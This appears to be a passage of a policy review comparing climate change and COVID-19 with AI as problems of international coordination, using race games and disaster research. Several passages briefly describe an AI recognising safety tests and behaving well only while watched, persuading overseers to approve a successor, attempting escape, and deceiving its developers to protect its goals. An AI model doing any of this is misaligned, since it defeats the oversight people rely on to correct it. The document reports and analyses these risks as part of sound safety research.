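Climate change and COVID-19 fit Skocpol's view. The United States backed the Montreal Protocol and paid for COVID-19 vaccines, but it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and had more COVID-19 deaths per person than most rich countries. Australia kept COVID-19 deaths low but repealed its carbon price. Even a country's response to a single danger can change over time. Czechia required masks in March 2020 and had few deaths that spring, yet a year later it had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the world.

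The same capacity can also produce opposite results, depending on the problem. Suppose each of 20 governments has an independent 80% chance of responding well. A task that only one of them needs to complete, such as inventing a vaccine, will then almost certainly succeed. Eradicating a disease requires all 20 to respond well, and the chance of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

Some people who think about AI risk find the differences between countries encouraging, because they show that governments can respond well to a new crisis. Sceptics reply that the good responses to COVID-19 may have depended on advantages that governments would not have against a new danger. Taiwan had learned from SARS, but no government has been through an AI catastrophe. People also knew the basics of how infections spread, and had simple defences such as masks and closed borders.

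The sceptics' point is strong for Taiwan but weaker for New Zealand and Iceland, which did well early on with almost no experience of SARS. Other advantages, such as good advisers whom leaders listen to or an administration that can do many things at once, could carry over to a new danger. The variation between countries shows that a bad response is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that most governments, or the ones that matter most, would respond well.

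### A better test

To test premise (3) properly, researchers would follow Geddes's advice and define the full set of cases before choosing any. The set could be every serious warning about a danger shared by several countries, regardless of what happened next. For example, they could collect all of these from the reports of UN agencies and national science academies in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. That list would include false alarms and forgotten successes as well as climate change.

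If the list were too long to study in full, researchers could draw a fairly large random sample from it. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that very small random samples cause serious problems too. If governments respond well to half of all warnings, a random sample of five will contain at least four successes or at least four failures 38% of the time. With a sample of 100, the estimated success rate would usually be within ten percentage points of the true rate. Researchers could also sample fast and slow dangers separately to see whether speed makes a difference.

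Judges would then read documents from the time and decide what an adequate response would have been, ideally before learning the outcome. They would give separate scores for whether governments saw the danger, agreed on a plan and carried it out. A government that spent little investigating a false alarm and then dropped it would score well.

Such a study could still make coordination look worse than it is, because experts may warn mostly about dangers that governments are neglecting. Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* shows that even data on "all countries" can be biased, because some states do not survive long enough to be included.

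Researchers can also record forecasts now, before the outcomes are known. In 2023, for example, Barnett estimated a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. One forecast is weak evidence, but a few hundred from both pessimists and optimists would show which group better predicts what governments do. The main drawback is the wait, since slow dangers can take decades to play out.

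## How does AI differ from climate change and pandemics as a problem of cooperation?

Premise (4) of the pessimistic argument holds that AI is the same kind of problem as climate change and COVID-19, and at least as hard. In all three, one party's choices can harm everyone. Most of the differences make cooperation on AI harder, but two important ones make it easier. Few organisations can build the most advanced systems, and those that build them recklessly could be among the victims.

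The table gives a rough judgement on each feature.

| Feature | AI compared with climate change | AI compared with a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Harder | Easier than an outbreak that spreads in weeks |
| Number of key actors | Easier, for now | Easier, for now |
| Gains from holding out | Harder | Harder |
| Expert agreement on the danger | Harder | Harder |
| Visibility of harm | Harder | Harder |
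| Substitutes | Harder | Harder |
| Checking compliance | Harder | About the same |
| Undoing a mistake | Harder | Harder |
| Whether the danger itself can act | Harder | Harder |
| Harm to whoever takes the risk | Easier | About the same |

### Speed and the number of actors

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three years, which is less time than governments spent negotiating the Pandemic Agreement.

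Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but the pace so far seems well established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths could be off by a factor of two or more. This pace makes cooperation on AI harder than on climate change, because governments have less time to negotiate and to correct rules that don't work.

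Cooperation on AI has the advantage of involving fewer actors. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These companies depend on a short supply chain for advanced chips, in which one Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all of the machines that print the most intricate patterns. Two governments and a few suppliers could therefore restrain most frontier development. Small numbers do not guarantee success, however. Barrett calculated that for some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation.

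This advantage also shrinks over time. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies stopped, others could soon reach the same level unless the agreement also covered them or limited their access to chips. Some followers learn by copying the leaders, so a pause would probably slow them but would not stop them.

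### The temptation to hold out

A country that refuses to cut emissions saves money and may attract some industry from abroad. An AI developer that keeps working while its rivals stop could win whole markets or give its country a military lead, so the temptation not to cooperate is stronger. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the commercial and military motives reinforce each other. Even if armies agreed to hold back, companies would still want to advance for profit, and their work would also have military uses.

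Competitors in AI may gain less from being first than they expect, because their lead will be brief if rivals can copy or steal a breakthrough within months. The spread of open-weight models makes an agreement harder to enforce, but it also reduces the gain from breaking one.

Substitutes helped protect the ozone layer and are helping to limit climate change, but no other technology offers everything that general-purpose AI may offer. Older and narrower systems, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the benefits with less danger. A pause would also delay the benefits rather than cancel them, though patients who need new drugs now may not be able to wait. During COVID-19, governments could tell people that restrictions would ease once vaccines arrived, but nobody can say when restrictions on AI could ease.

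### Seeing the danger and checking on others

AI researchers disagree about the danger far more than climate scientists do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many experts are worried, but a government that would rather not act can easily find others who are not.

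People who worry about AI may still fear different things. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. Its task was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recounts that the group's conditions filled a spreadsheet and ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

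Conitzer thinks the members were picturing different futures. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's software, others AI running factories and robots, and others AI whose thinking people could not follow. Climate negotiators at least argue about the same quantity, the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, which any country can measure.

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave outside assessors a high level of access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. A company that hides its methods from competitors also makes it harder for governments and rivals to judge the danger. Some harm is already visible,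 and Conitzer considers the risk to computer security undeniable after several hacking incidents. But such incidents are weak evidence about whether people could lose control of a much more capable system.

Compliance with an AI agreement is harder to check than compliance with a climate agreement, because fuel records give a fairly good estimate of each country's emissions, while people can copy software in seconds and use the same model in a hospital or an army. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several proposals to check the hardware instead, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. One of the researchers it covers, Mauricio Baker, argues that hardware checks could make AI agreements about as manageable to verify as nuclear arms agreements, if governments develop the methods in time. However, chips give off no radiation that could reveal them, and once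 someone publishes a trained model, controls on chips cannot undo the release.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Governments could start with weak climate pledges in 2015 and plan to strengthen them later, because each tonne of emissions adds only a little to the damage. Some of that damage is permanent, but later cuts still help. A company can withdraw a faulty AI model from its own servers, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. If people lost control of an AI system more capable than themselves, they might never regain control. Societies usually learn to manage risk by trial and error, which would work poorly in that case.

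AI may also respond to attempts to control it. Carbon dioxide does not react to being measured, and a virus can evolve to evade a vaccine but cannot plan. An AI system might recognise a safety test and behave well only until it ends, so a good result could mislead the people relying on it. It might also persuade them to continue. Conitzer suspects that people would struggle to overrule a superhuman AI that argued an even more capable successor was safe, given how readily judges may defer to simple computer scores in bail decisions.

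The same abilities could make the problem easier, since AI can find security holes and help with safety research. Carbon dioxide has no comparable use in fighting climate change. Many people at AI companies hope to automate research on alignment, which means making AI pursue what is good for people. Conitzer sees a flaw in automating all of it. Building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get that system right on their own.

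Dasdan has tried to combine such comparisons into a single number, based on grades for the number of actors, the harm they do to one another, the temptation to stop cooperating, the loss if everyone does so, and the difficulty of enforcement. AI governance scores 3,981 and climate change 1,000. On a four-level scale, Dasdan grades AI two levels higher for temptation and one level higher for difficulty of enforcement, and just these three steps produce the whole gap. AI and climate change get the same grade for the number of actors because Dasdan counts everyone who develops or uses AI. Counting only a few leading laboratories would cut the AI score to about 1,600. The reliability of the scores depends on the grades, which are Dasdan's own judgements.

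### A game with two developers

The last row of the table can change what kind of cooperation problem AI is, even though more of the features favour the pessimists. Suppose two developers each choose between being careful and racing. If both are careful, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the careful one gets 2, but there is a probability p of a disaster that reduces each developer's payoff by 20. If both race, each gets 5, and the probability of the disaster is q.

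| Own choice | Other's choice | Average result | If p = 0.1 and q = 0.2 | If p = 0.3 and q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Careful | 10 − 20p | 8 | 4 |
| Careful | Race | 2 − 20p | 0 | −4 |
| Race | Race | 5 − 20q | 1 | −3 |

With the lower risks, a developer does better by racing whether the other developer races (1 instead of 0) or not (8 instead of 6). Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 6 each by not racing. This is a prisoners' dilemma, like the free-riding model of emissions.

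With the higher risks, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful (6 instead of 4), and slightly better to race if its rival races (−3 instead of −4). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The developers no longer need anyone to punish cheating, but they need to trust each other. In this example, being careful is the better choice for a developer that thinks the chance of its rival being careful is more than one in three. The developers need more trust if they both believe racing is less dangerous. If the risks were only p = 0.22 and q = 0.32, that chance would have to exceed 71%.

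Belief in the danger has this effect because the racer would suffer from the disaster too. In the 20-country climate example, a country gets back only a tenth of what it spends, so its estimate of the harm would have to rise tenfold before cutting emissions paid for itself. In the AI game, the estimated risk from racing alone has to rise only from 10% to just over 20%.

The developers also have to share the belief. If one thinks the lower risks are correct, it will race, and its more worried rival will then do better to race too. Both will also race if each considers itself safe and the other reckless. A developer that puts the risk at 10% if it races alone and 30% if its rival does will still choose to race.

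These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 10, the risk would have to exceed 70% for a developer to prefer being careful when its rival is careful.

### What published race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows when the teams are more hostile to one another and when they know more about one another's progress. The model assumes, however, that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy, so a team racing against such an enemy has little reason to hold back.

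Newer models drop that assumption. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Let A be the value of getting there first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country still beats one that rushes, and c the expected harm to each country from the extra risk. A country that rushes alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. If it is less, both countries can keep to a careful pace, provided each expects the other to do so. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the threshold is c = 2.4.

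Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until someone builds AGI. In this version, cooperation is easier when careful work brings large benefits before AGI arrives and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because a country that cheats has more to lose from future retaliation. This suggests that an agreement would be easier to sustain while AGI still seems far off, although governments may then feel less need for one.

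In the RAND model, a second country that rushes adds no further risk. Conitzer shows that this assumption changes the game. Suppose that starting recursive self-improvement is worth 1 to whoever starts it and does expected damage r to each of two players. If the damage doubles when both start, the game is a prisoners' dilemma only when r is between ½ and 1. Above 1, starting hurts the player who does it more than it helps, so neither should start, whatever the other does. If a second start adds no damage, the game is never a prisoners' dilemma, and it is a stag hunt whenever r is above 1.

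Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well light them too, because the house is already at risk. Both would be safer in the dark, but they have always lit small candles and may keep lighting candles out of habit when only large ones are on sale. AI companies might drift into a dangerous race in the same way, after years of competing over weaker systems.

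In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, a "trust dilemma". They argue that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

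Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad an AI disaster would have to be for states to prefer pausing development to racing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The calculation assumes a 15% risk of disaster if a racing state wins. By their formulas, two equally matched and bitterly hostile states will race if they think a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

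Uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive in this model, because a state that cheats is less sure of winning. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment, however, uncertainty about where the tipping point lay destroyed cooperation, because students could not tell whether one more contribution would help.

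The model also has a more worrying outcome, in which the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it. This happens only when one state has a lead. When the two are almost level, the greater danger is that both race, because the temptation to cut corners is then strongest.

None of these models can show which game the real developers are playing, because nobody has measured the prize or the risk. As Roussel and colleagues note, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, and their companies have kept competing. The three leaders may think the prize outweighs the risk, distrust one another, or believe their own company would be the safest winner.

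Beliefs about rivals are just as uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, American leaders may be racing a competitor that is less committed than they think. But Roussel and colleagues also mention a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, so a Chinese company can be racing even if its government is not.

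### Is climate policy a good model for AI?

Some writers use climate change to recommend AI policies rather than to predict failure. An article in Resources, a magazine on energy and the environment, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It applies to AI the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of climate catastrophe justifies strong action, because the loss would be so large. The article calls for legal limits now, since AI's worst risks may be years away rather than decades. It also recommends planning early for workers who lose their jobs, as researchers have urged for coal and oil towns, and creating a permanent public fund like those of some oil producers.

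These proposals are sensible, but the article acknowledges that the US government has left many good climate policies "gathering dust". Weitzman's argument explains why governments should act, but it doesn't show that they will.

The IPCC is the most popular model for an AI institution. Chatonsky, for example, wants a similar panel for AI. A shared assessment would address the disagreement among experts, which is one of AI's main disadvantages. In the two-developer game, a shared belief in the danger makes care worthwhile. But the IPCC publishes a full assessment only every six or seven years, and it relies mostly on published research. A panel for AI would have to report much more often and get access to evidence that companies now keep secret. It would also need to be free to report that a danger is smaller than people fear, or governments would have little reason to trust it.

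*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, rejects the comparison. It argues that most problems of cooperation become easier with time. In an overfished sea, for example, cheating brings in less as the fish run out, everyone can see the damage, and the fleets meet again each year and can punish cheats. The essay predicts that climate change will follow this pattern and become a stag hunt, a situation in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. It argues that AGI will not become easier in this way, because a lead grows over time and the first to succeed may end the competition.

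The essay is probably too optimistic about climate change, since in Barrett's model greater damage reduces the size of the treaty that countries can sustain. According to the essay, the AGI race could still become a stag hunt if the racers came to expect to lose control of what they built. Beliefs about the danger could therefore be decisive, as in the race models, but in the essay's account those beliefs would change only through evidence and persuasion.

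### What can an analogy support?

People compare AI to many things, including climate change. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons, including a brain, a weapon, electricity and an alien. It has no separate entry for climate change, and the closest entries are "environmental pollutant" and "global priority for shared good".

Maas argues that an analogy for AI can be more or less suitable for a purpose but not simply wrong, and does not try to pick the best one. The choice still affects policy. The name "IPCC for AI", for example, carries hidden assumptions about which problems need a global body and whether governments could create one. But such effects can be modest. In a 2011 experiment Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher law enforcement than people who read about it as a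 "virus", but most people in both groups favoured it.

According to Hatz's review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, an analogy can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It can also make bold ideas easier to discuss by providing precedents, such as the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control that governments seriously considered after 1945. An analogy can also show what to avoid. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead, so an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage may fail for the same reason.

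None of these uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. Hatz points out that differences can also be informative, such as when an inspection method that works for uranium does not work for software. A forecast requires a closer similarity, because it assumes that the causes of the earlier outcome are also present in the new case. Hatz notes that we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, and that nuclear weapons provide only one case to study.

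Premise (4) is a forecast of this kind. Of the two main explanations for slow climate action, free riding applies only in part to AI, because a reckless developer may bear much of the harm itself. Distributive conflict applies more easily. AI companies and their investors would lose a great deal from strict limits, while the people those limits would protect are numerous, scattered and often unaware of the risk. Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, each would still have to overrule powerful companies at home to impose such limits.

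## Would an early AI disaster lead governments to act?

Some people who think governments are neglecting the danger from AI expect an early AI disaster to change that. COVID-19 is the main evidence against them, because it killed millions of people and governments then did fairly little to prevent another pandemic. Research on other disasters is more encouraging, and suggests that a sudden AI disaster could well lead to new rules, though perhaps not against the most important danger.

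### Krakovna's argument from COVID-19

AI safety researchers often consider a slow takeoff safer than a fast one. Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so people would see AI transforming the economy before the most extreme growth began.

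Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, lists three advantages of a slow takeoff: institutions can learn from problems with weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the danger is serious. Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered all three advantages and that most institutions wasted them.

Governments had learned from SARS, but they did not adapt the lessons to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Most Western countries had at least a month's warning but did not use it to stock up on protective equipment. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, so anyone who acted early risked seeming to overreact. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where people who dismiss the danger often sound prudent and those who want early action seem panicked.

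Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. She called the essay fairly speculative and later added a more hopeful example, in which governments generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. Small AI disasters might similarly give institutions practice in responding, at least to warnings like those they had already seen.

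### Rohin Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the comparison holds. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but in a slow takeoff governments would have years. Shah accepted that AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions.

The extra time may help less than Shah suggests. Krakovna pointed out that the response in 2020 is the better guide to a takeoff lasting months, while preparation before 2020 is the better guide to a slow one. Governments had more than 16 years between the end of the SARS outbreak and the start of COVID-19, yet most still ran short of masks.

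Shah also argued that people can prevent an AI disaster by not deploying a dangerous system, whereas with a pandemic they mostly have to limit the damage from a disease that already exists. Krakovna replied that societies can also make pandemics less likely, by reducing contact with wild animals and preventing laboratory leaks. Shah agreed, but did not think societies could rule pandemics out. This difference makes an AI disaster easier to prevent than a pandemic, provided that someone can and will stop every reckless developer.

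Shah also argued that AI would bring fewer new problems than COVID-19 had. He expected the underlying causes of misbehaviour to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, so lessons from weak systems would carry over to strong ones. COVID-19, by contrast, caused a worldwide mask shortage, whereas in earlier epidemics a country could have bought masks from places the disease had not reached. Other commenters objected that governments had failed at simple, well-understood tasks, and Krakovna thought anyone expecting a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen the shortage. Shah conceded that this weakened his argument about new problems, but not his other two arguments.

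Shah then extrapolated purely from COVID-19. Humanity kept deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, so by analogy it would suffer some bad effects from AI but avoid the worst, and would not go extinct. Shah did not find this reasoning convincing, but offered it as an answer to people who list civilisation's failures and predict another. The answer is fair, though it assumes that an AI disaster can be partly averted.

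### Soares and the test of pathogen research

In early 2021 Nate Soares advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as practice. One obvious goal was a ban on gain-of-function research. Governments fund much of this research, and according to Soares only a handful of scientists are pushing for it. Limits on AI would face far more opposition, because companies expect to make fortunes from AI and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

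Soares judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" by 2022, and argued that if a pandemic could not bring about the easy ban, an AI warning shot would not bring about the hard one. In Soares's view, anyone who expected governments to act more sensibly after a warning shot had to explain why good advisers would have so much more influence by then. Soares had some sympathy for the idea that such advisers would be more senior in 20 years, but doubted that they would make much difference.

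The argument works only if a government's response depends mainly on how hard the task is. Several commenters replied that COVID-19 is only one case and a government can fail at an easy task but succeed at a harder one. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than restricting pathogen research, although the superpowers had strong reasons to do it.

Restricting pathogen research may also be a harder test than it looks, because although the research has few defenders, few voters demand a ban. One commenter said that a lack of grassroots support had helped to block $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in President Biden's main spending bill, and others asked what campaigns anyone had actually run. After an AI disaster, frightened voters might push harder for limits on AI than they did for limits on laboratories.

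A defender of Soares read the argument more narrowly. On this reading, AI requires better performance than any government has ever shown, and the pandemic was a rare chance to test whether safety advocates could bring about such an improvement. Past successes, such as fixing the year 2000 computer problem, do not refute this version, but it depends on the assumption that AI requires unprecedented performance.

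Even if no law changes, a warning shot could also persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques, spend more on alignment research or slow down. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* suggests that a safety agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be alarmed, and they are far fewer than the officials and politicians needed for a national law. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that it can verify.

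Since 2022 the United States has restricted funding for gain-of-function research, so "approximately nothing" is no longer accurate. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) acknowledge the American change but see little or no global coordination, and think politics may have made the problem harder to solve. The restrictions show that governments can act on such a warning, but this took five years. METR reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double more than 16 times in five years.

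### Will people react before a disaster?

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett takes the opposite view to Soares, arguing that governments will regulate AI by default and tighten the rules as its effects become visible. He gives three reasons: people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI will improve noticeably over years, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

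Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about extinction. This happened while AI was still fairly harmless, and Barnett thought impressive new language models had prompted it more than any campaign. Political attention has been less steady than Barnett's account implied. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Chatham House, describes the United States as shielding its AI industry from regulation and the EU as moving from safety towards competitiveness. But Barnett's main forecast runs to 2035, and public concern could bring the rules back.

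Barnett worries more about bad rules than about missing ones. Barnett's example is a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music, even for lawful uses. Critics say it discouraged computer security research and did little to stop piracy.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect warnings to be unclear. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Early attempts by AI systems to escape human control may happen only rarely and in artificial tests, so developers can explain them away. Later attempts will be more competent, but by then people will be used to hearing about them.

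They also think that any disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak AI, which makes it easy to draw the wrong lesson. Suppose a terrorist tricks an AI into helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies could argue for speeding up, either because the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics or because a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

Even a clear failure may teach developers little. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers could work out the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to its causes in the same way. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

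Others hope that politicians will act without a disaster. *Warning shots* argues that politicians could usually wait for one because their own lives were not at stake, whereas AI threatens them too. It predicts that leaders who realise this will treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. This fits the two-developer game, in which belief in a shared danger makes caution worthwhile, but it leaves open how leaders would come to believe in the danger without a warning.

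### What research on disasters shows

Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how disasters change policy. John Kingdon described three things that have to come together to open a brief window of opportunity: a problem that has politicians' attention, a worked-out proposal, and a favourable political mood. A town council may have known for years that a junction is dangerous and already have a plan for traffic lights, but pay for them only after a fatal crash.

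Kingdon called such a crash a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or show that it could follow, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most of these events change which issues dominate debate. They can also set off a struggle between groups that want to broaden the issue and groups that want to contain it. An AI company that blamed a disaster on one careless customer would be trying to contain the issue.

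Disasters draw attention much more easily than they change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) counted how often the US Congress and *The New York Times* mentioned several infectious diseases between 1995 and 2020. COVID-19 came to dominate the agendas of both, and Congress passed 11 laws on it between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened existing rules, but none aimed to prevent another pandemic.

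DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues also found that COVID-19 was not a typical focusing event. Experts had expected a pandemic, it affected the whole world, it lasted for months, and American policymakers knew about the virus weeks before the public did. A long crisis keeps governments busy with relief and leaves them little time to learn from it. DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic had passed, but it did not approve President Biden's large request for preparedness money.

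COVID-19 is a weaker test of whether an early AI disaster would lead governments to act if that disaster is sudden. If AI suddenly shut down a country's hospitals for a day, the event would look more like the disasters that Birkland studied than like a pandemic. If AI instead did harm gradually, by taking jobs or by making decisions that people no longer checked, COVID-19 and climate change would be better guides to how governments would respond.

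### An oil spill and a school shooting

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how a focusing event can change the law. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued over oil spills for more than a decade without agreeing on a law, but within 17 months of the spill it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act made companies liable for more of the cost of spills and required new tankers to have double hulls.

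American school shootings attract at least as much attention and have changed much less. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A proposal to require background checks for more gun sales was ready and most Americans supported it, but in April 2013 it won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on very divisive issues, each side may use a disaster to flood the debate with its own account of the problem.

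Whether governments act depends more on the strength of the opposition than on the kind of disaster. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, Parliament banned almost all private handguns within two years. British gun owners were fewer and less powerful than American ones. Oil spills do not always lead to new laws. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010 was more than ten times as large as the one in Alaska, but Congress passed no comparable safety law, although regulators tightened their own rules.

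AI companies today are rich and have allies in government, which makes their industry look more like the American gun industry than like the oil tanker industry in 1989. But few voters are as attached to AI as many American gun owners are to their guns, so a disaster might quickly weaken the companies' political influence.

### What decides the response

People first have to agree that AI caused the harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that the political response depends on whether people blame AI, not on whether AI was responsible. Experts can also undermine a warning by disagreeing about it. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, recalls that AI safety researchers once agreed that they would want to stop if a model deceived its developers to protect its goals. When an Anthropic experiment found something like this, researchers argued about whether it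 counted.

A ready proposal matters because the opportunity to act after a disaster passes quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the United States had drafted an agreement to phase down HFCs years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took less than five months to adopt two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. They were able to negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed.

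Someone also has to push for the proposal, and whoever is best prepared may push for the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised them, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq and used the attacks to argue for it. After an AI disaster, officials who already wanted to race China faster might do the same. A disaster, even one caused by a weak AI, could also help officials who already favoured a ban on superintelligence to argue for it.

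Wilkinson and colleagues find four conditions behind governments' stronger response to the 2008 financial crisis than to COVID-19. All the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the crisis was spreading, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act fast. Governments then agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. During COVID-19, countries blamed one another for the virus, many people distrusted the experts, and the WHO could not enforce anything.

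The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to only a partial response from governments. The malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it handles such attacks, but international rules barely changed because no international body was responsible for acting.

These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from very few cases. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three crises to illustrate different kinds of response, and Geddes's warning about choosing cases by their outcomes applies here. COVID-19 also had some of the features they recommend, since it hurt every major power and the WHO already existed. The ability of a few officials to act fast probably matters a great deal, but we can't tell how much from three crises.

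### Planning for an AI crisis

One forecaster put the chance that warning shots would turn an expected catastrophe into a good outcome at about 0.7%. That figure is the product of a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens, a 50% chance that AI safety advocates have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan adopted, and a 5% chance that the plan is enough. If advocates were certain to have a good plan and the influence to get it adopted, the result would be almost 4%. The numbers are quick guesses, but they show why some researchers now work on plans for a crisis that may never happen.

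Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross, set up emergency hotlines and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls for emergency plans, because AI that sped up AI research would leave less time to adapt.

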